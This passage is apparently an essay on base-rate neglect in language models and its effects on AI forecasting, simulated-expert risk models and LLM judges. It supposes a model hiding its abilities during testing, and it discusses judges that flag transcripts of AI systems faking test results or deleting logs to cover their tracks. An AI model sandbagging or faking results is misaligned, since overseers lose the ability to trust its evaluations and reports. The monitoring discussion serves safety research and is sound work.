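The easiest test would reuse Imran and colleagues' published data. Adding the log prior odds to their regression would estimate how far the prior weight differs from 1, though the estimate would need correcting for random error in the measured priors. Running the same test on the models' chat versions would show whether the weight falls after later training.

A better experiment would test one model at each stage of its training, asking it about hundreds of people and varying the base rate and the strength of the description independently. Beucler and colleagues' database could supply the material.

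| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | A low prior weight from the first stage, especially when the prompt reads like a story |
| Preference training | A prior weight near 1 after text prediction and a clear fall after training on pairs |
| Metacognitive myopia | Too much weight on repeated or unreliable evidence at every stage |
| Next-word prediction | A prior weight near 1 or higher, measured against the frequencies in the training text |

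If the weight fell after training on pairs, the developers could repeat that stage with two sets of pairs, one balanced between common and rare answers and one in natural proportions. If Li and Rui's conjecture is right, the weight would fall more with the balanced set. If it fell equally with both, the raters' preferences would be a more likely cause.

Researchers could also look at a model's internal activity while it answers, as in CogBias, a line of work on measuring and reducing bias inside models. For the Adam problem, they could check whether the activity contains the size of each field when the model gives its probability. If it does, the model has recalled the base rate but failed to use it, and if it doesn't, the model has failed to recall it. They could then alter the activity and see whether the answers improve. They would need to test common fields as well as rare ones, because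 a change that lowered every probability would seem to fix the neglect whenever the right answer was low.

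## What this means for forecasts and priors in safety research

Safety researchers use probabilities from language models to forecast AI progress, policy and harm, to fill in quantitative risk estimates, and to decide whether a transcript shows an AI system misbehaving. Base-rate neglect would harm each use differently, partly because the base rate comes from a different source. Forecasters have to choose the base rate, risk analysts often write it into the prompt, and developers who monitor transcripts can try to measure it.

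### Forecasts of policy and harm

Forecasts about AI often come as scenarios, and extra detail can make a scenario more convincing even though it can't make it more probable. In one hypothetical scenario, a model hides its abilities during testing, its developer releases it under commercial pressure, a criminal group steals it, and a power grid fails. Each event helps to explain the next, so the story fits what a worried reader expects, and a forecaster who judges by resemblance will give it a high probability. But if each step has a 30% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a 0.8% chance.

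Low forecasts are harder to assess. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported two commercial forecasting systems' estimates of the chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. The post's author, who belongs to a movement that has put money and energy into such a treaty, argued that the question lay outside the range of events these systems are probably good at forecasting.

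The low figures don't show whether the systems used base rates or neglected them. A forecaster who judged only by resemblance would also answer low, because such a treaty fits badly with most news about the two countries. If the true chance is 0.1%, an answer of 1% is ten times too high, and if it is 10%, the systems may have relied too much on the lack of precedent. The post also gives no deadline for the treaty, and a 1% chance within two years is a different forecast from a 1% chance ever.

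The rough agreement between the systems is little evidence that their estimates are right, since both may run on similar frontier models and share the same mistaken base rate. Asking them about a treaty to slow AI with any kind of verification would be more informative. If they gave a lower probability for that than for a treaty with a specific kind of verification, they would be making the same mistake as people make in the Linda problem, where extra detail makes an event seem more likely.

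### Simulated experts

Some risk analysts now use language models in place of human experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Each model calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The researchers set a baseline for each factor without AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task.

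The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make these estimates, and nine took part. The experts covered only one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That model needs 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five invented expert profiles. The prompt stated the baseline, as in the Jason test, so Claude only had to keep using it after reading about an impressive AI capability.

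To validate the method, the researchers compared the simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware model, and one expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These gaps compound, because halving three of the factors divides the expected damage by eight. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

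Human estimates are an imperfect standard, however. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline and seems to have ignored it.

Some of the simulated estimates look like judgments by resemblance. The prompt said that the hypothetical AI could solve a certain task and all the easier ones, so the estimated help to attackers should never have fallen when the task was harder, but sometimes it did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have considered how relevant the task seemed to the step of the attack it was estimating. They also allow that the model may have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than they did when they ranked them.

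The simulated experts also failed to carry over the baseline's uncertainty. Many baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, and the model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

average = (minimum + 4 × most probable value + maximum) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack ranges from $0.1 million to $20 million, with a most likely value of $1 million and an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert estimating the damage with AI raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $2 million, the average falls to $1.15 million. AI then appears to reduce the damage by 71%, even though the expert expects a typical attack to do more. Murray and colleagues think this effect helps explain why two of their nine models showed less risk with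 current AI than without it.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts more thoroughly. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise. Nobody can observe the true probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Five simulated experts saw all the results except one and estimated the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at .91 to .98 and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

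When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to −.22 on one benchmark and −.40 on another. Lorenz and Fritz call this noise, but a forecaster who used the base rate would also produce a negative correlation. Leaving out a high score lowers the average of the others, so someone who always guessed that average would have a correlation of exactly −1. The panels may therefore have moved towards the group average when they had little other information, much as most models did with the uninformative description of Jason. The experiment doesn't show how they would weigh a base rate against vivid evidence that conflicts with it.

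Lorenz and Fritz also used GPT-5.1 to repeat the human study from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In that study, experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with an AI system's help, given that the chance was 25% without it. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the two human panels by an average of 5 points. But the panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

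In another repeated study, the simulated experts applied a base rate where they shouldn't have. The question was about the size of the ransom among victims who pay, and the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. Four of the five experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. A risk model that also included the 30% elsewhere would count it twice. When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

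Five expert profiles run on one model give less independent estimates than five separate experts would. In the first round, estimates differed by 2.4 points between profiles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models with the same profile. After the simulated experts had read the summary, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. If a model has the wrong base rate, its simulated experts will probably agree on it, so using several models is a better check than using several profiles.

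Prompts that ask for self-criticism are unlikely to be enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes instructing the simulated expert to check its first estimate for over- or underconfidence, but similar requests barely changed the forecasts in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also warn of circularity, because the systems being assessed would be estimating their own risk. They don't reject the method, since human experts are scarce and expensive, but they call for rigorous validation and human oversight.

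### A prior for superhuman AI

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to find GPT-4's priors without asking for them. In one task, they gave the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again, for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains. If the model draws each answer at random from its Bayesian posterior, the later answers will follow its prior whatever the starting age.

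The researchers validated the method on subjects for which psychologists had already estimated people's priors, such as lifespans and cake baking times. GPT-4's priors looked similar to people's, though the researchers had to compare them by eye with published graphs. They also checked whether the priors they found for cause and effect could predict GPT-4's other answers on that subject. These priors did only slightly better than assuming all values were equally probable, with a correlation of .86 instead of .85 for causes that produce an effect and .79 instead of .72 for causes that prevent one.

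Zhu and Griffiths repeatedly gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The median answer was 2042. They had no outcome to compare it with. GPT-4 could also have produced this median without having a prior over dates, because the procedure picked each new year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and the previous answer. If GPT-4 had answered "ten years later" every time, its answers would have settled on a median of about 2043.

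Base-rate neglect would also distort the method. A model that gives its prior half the proper weight behaves like a Bayesian with a flatter prior, and the chains converge on that flatter prior. If the model's prior for an event is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the method would give odds of about 1 to 10, or 9%. That figure is useful for predicting the model's answers, but it would mislead a risk analyst who wants to know what the model has learned about how often such events happen. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes how to check for this problem by inferring a prior from the model's predictions and comparing it with the model's stated prior.

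### Judging transcripts for rare misconduct

Developers can use one language model as a judge to read transcripts of another's work and flag misconduct, such as faking a test result. Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct, and the judge flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million transcripts, 100 contain misconduct, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the others. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged transcripts, or 0.9%, contain misconduct.

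The same judge would appear very accurate on a test set in which half the transcripts contained misconduct, because 99% of those it flagged would be real cases. If it learned to estimate probabilities from that set, it might assign a 99% probability of misconduct to a typical flagged transcript in ordinary use, where the correct figure is 0.9%. This mistake is easy to make because harmless transcripts can resemble misconduct. For example, a model that deletes log files looks like it is covering something up, but deleting old logs is also routine maintenance.

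Readers of the results can neglect the base rate too. If they took the share of flagged transcripts, about 1%, as the rate of misconduct, they would overestimate it a hundredfold. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if they know the false alarm rate very precisely. A false alarm rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would add 100 false alarms, as many as there are real cases.

Telling the judge that misconduct is rare could lead developers to miss more of it. A judge that used the base rate correctly would give most suspicious transcripts a probability below 1%, and a developer who investigated only those above 50% would miss nearly all the real cases. Reading 10,094 transcripts to find 95 real cases may be worthwhile if the misconduct is serious enough. It is therefore better to have the judge rate the strength of the evidence and set the threshold for human review according to how harmful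 a missed case would be.

Unlike Kahneman and Tversky, developers can measure the likelihood ratio by running the judge on transcripts that people have already labelled and counting how often it flags those with and without misconduct. In this example the ratio is 95, and a program can multiply it by the prior odds. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the share of real cases to 47% among transcripts that both checks flag. The same model reading the transcript again would probably repeat many of its mistakes. The measured ratio could also be too high if the labelled misconduct was staged and easier to spot than real misconduct.

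### When there is no precedent

Past frequencies may be a poor guide to the events that worry safety researchers most. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no historical analogue. A forecaster who relies too heavily on base rates can miss a real change, as has happened repeatedly with AI progress.

A 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities the two groups gave to AI results that later happened. Three of these results are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

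| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The ratios between the two columns multiply to about 65, so if the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because faster progress in language models helps to explain all of them, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in contests that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, but by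 the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

Mathematics provides a more recent example. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems named in 2000. This happened in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035, but only 17 people had contributed to it, and the question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

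The forecast for a question like this depends heavily on the reference class. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that one solved problem out of seven isn't much to go on. One solution in 25 years implies about an 18% chance that anyone solves another within five years. A forecaster who used AI's record on mathematics tests as the reference class would have expected much faster progress.

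Experts are not always better forecasters, though. Across all 38 questions that had resolved in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both carbon capture and AI, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Some of the experts' success may therefore reflect general optimism about AI rather than better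 judgment of each question.

A forecaster who is unsure which reference class applies can combine the base rates from several, weighting each by the probability that its class is the right one. Suppose past cases imply a 1% chance of some event, but there is a 10% chance that the field has changed so much that 50% is more accurate. The forecast is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. If something happens that is ten times as probable in a changed field as in an unchanged one, the chance that the field has changed rises from 10% to 53%, and the forecast rises to 27%. This jump follows from Bayes' rule, so a model can change its forecast sharply without neglecting the base rate.

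Choosing reference classes and their weights still takes judgment. Asking models to consider several reference classes hardly improved their forecasts in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments, so researchers may need to choose the classes and weights themselves and state their choices.

### Checking a forecast for neglect

Researchers can combine the tests from earlier sections to check a single forecast. Suppose they ask a language model for the probability that a developer will withdraw a newly released model within 90 days because of a safety problem. After reading a file with test results, a leaked memo and an angry letter from a senator, the language model answers 64%. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

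The researcher starts a new conversation, leaves out the file, and asks what share of major releases developers have withdrawn in this way. The model answers 4%, and a count of past releases confirms it. Asking in a separate conversation keeps the file from inflating this figure, the way Adam's description seems to have inflated GPT-4o's. Raising the estimate from 4% to 64% would require the file to be about 43 times as probable for a release that the developer later withdraws as for one it doesn't. A memo, a letter and some test results seem too weak to support that ratio.

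Next, the researcher gives the model the same file with different base rates, telling it to treat each as correct.

| Stated base rate | Model's answer | Answer if the likelihood ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 64% | 14% |
| 20% | 74% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |

At a base rate of 50%, the prior odds are 1, so the model's answer of 80% implies a likelihood ratio of 4. With that ratio, its forecast at a base rate of 4% should be 14%. The model's answers rise far too little with the base rate, and its prior weight is only about a quarter. The corrected forecast assumes that the model has judged the strength of the evidence in the file correctly and doesn't lean towards yes. Asking it for the probability that the developer won't withdraw its product would help detect such a lean.

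The researcher then removes the vivid material, leaving the test results and a plain summary of the memo. At a stated base rate of 50%, the model's estimate is now 67%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2 and a corrected forecast of 8%. Whether 8% or 14% is better depends on whether the removed material was real evidence. A senator's letter might make withdrawal more likely, but the memo's emotional wording probably doesn't.

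Similarity ratings help show what the model relies on instead of the base rate. In another conversation, the model rates the file's resemblance to a typical case of withdrawal at 80 out of 100. It gives the same rating to a file about a developer correcting a published safety report, a much more common event with a base rate of 40%. If the model puts the probability of a correction at 66%, the two forecasts are almost equal even though the prior odds differ by a factor of 16. One such pair could be a coincidence, but dozens would be strong evidence of neglect.

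Finally, the researcher compares the model with a constant forecast on other releases. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a model may have seen the outcomes of past events in its training data, so the releases should be more recent than that data. Suppose developers withdraw 2 of 50 such releases. Always answering 4% gives a Brier score of 0.038, and the model is useful only if it scores lower. With only two withdrawals, chance has a large effect on that comparison, but the model's average forecast is still informative. An average of 15% implies 7.5 withdrawals, and if every release had a 15% chance of withdrawal, there would be two or fewer only about 1.4% of the time.

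For an event without precedent, such as the treaty to slow AI, researchers can't count past cases or test a constant forecast. They can still vary the base rate stated in the prompt, which doesn't require knowing the true rate. If a system answers 1% when the prompt says that 2% of comparable treaty proposals have succeeded, it should answer about 11% when the prompt says 20%.
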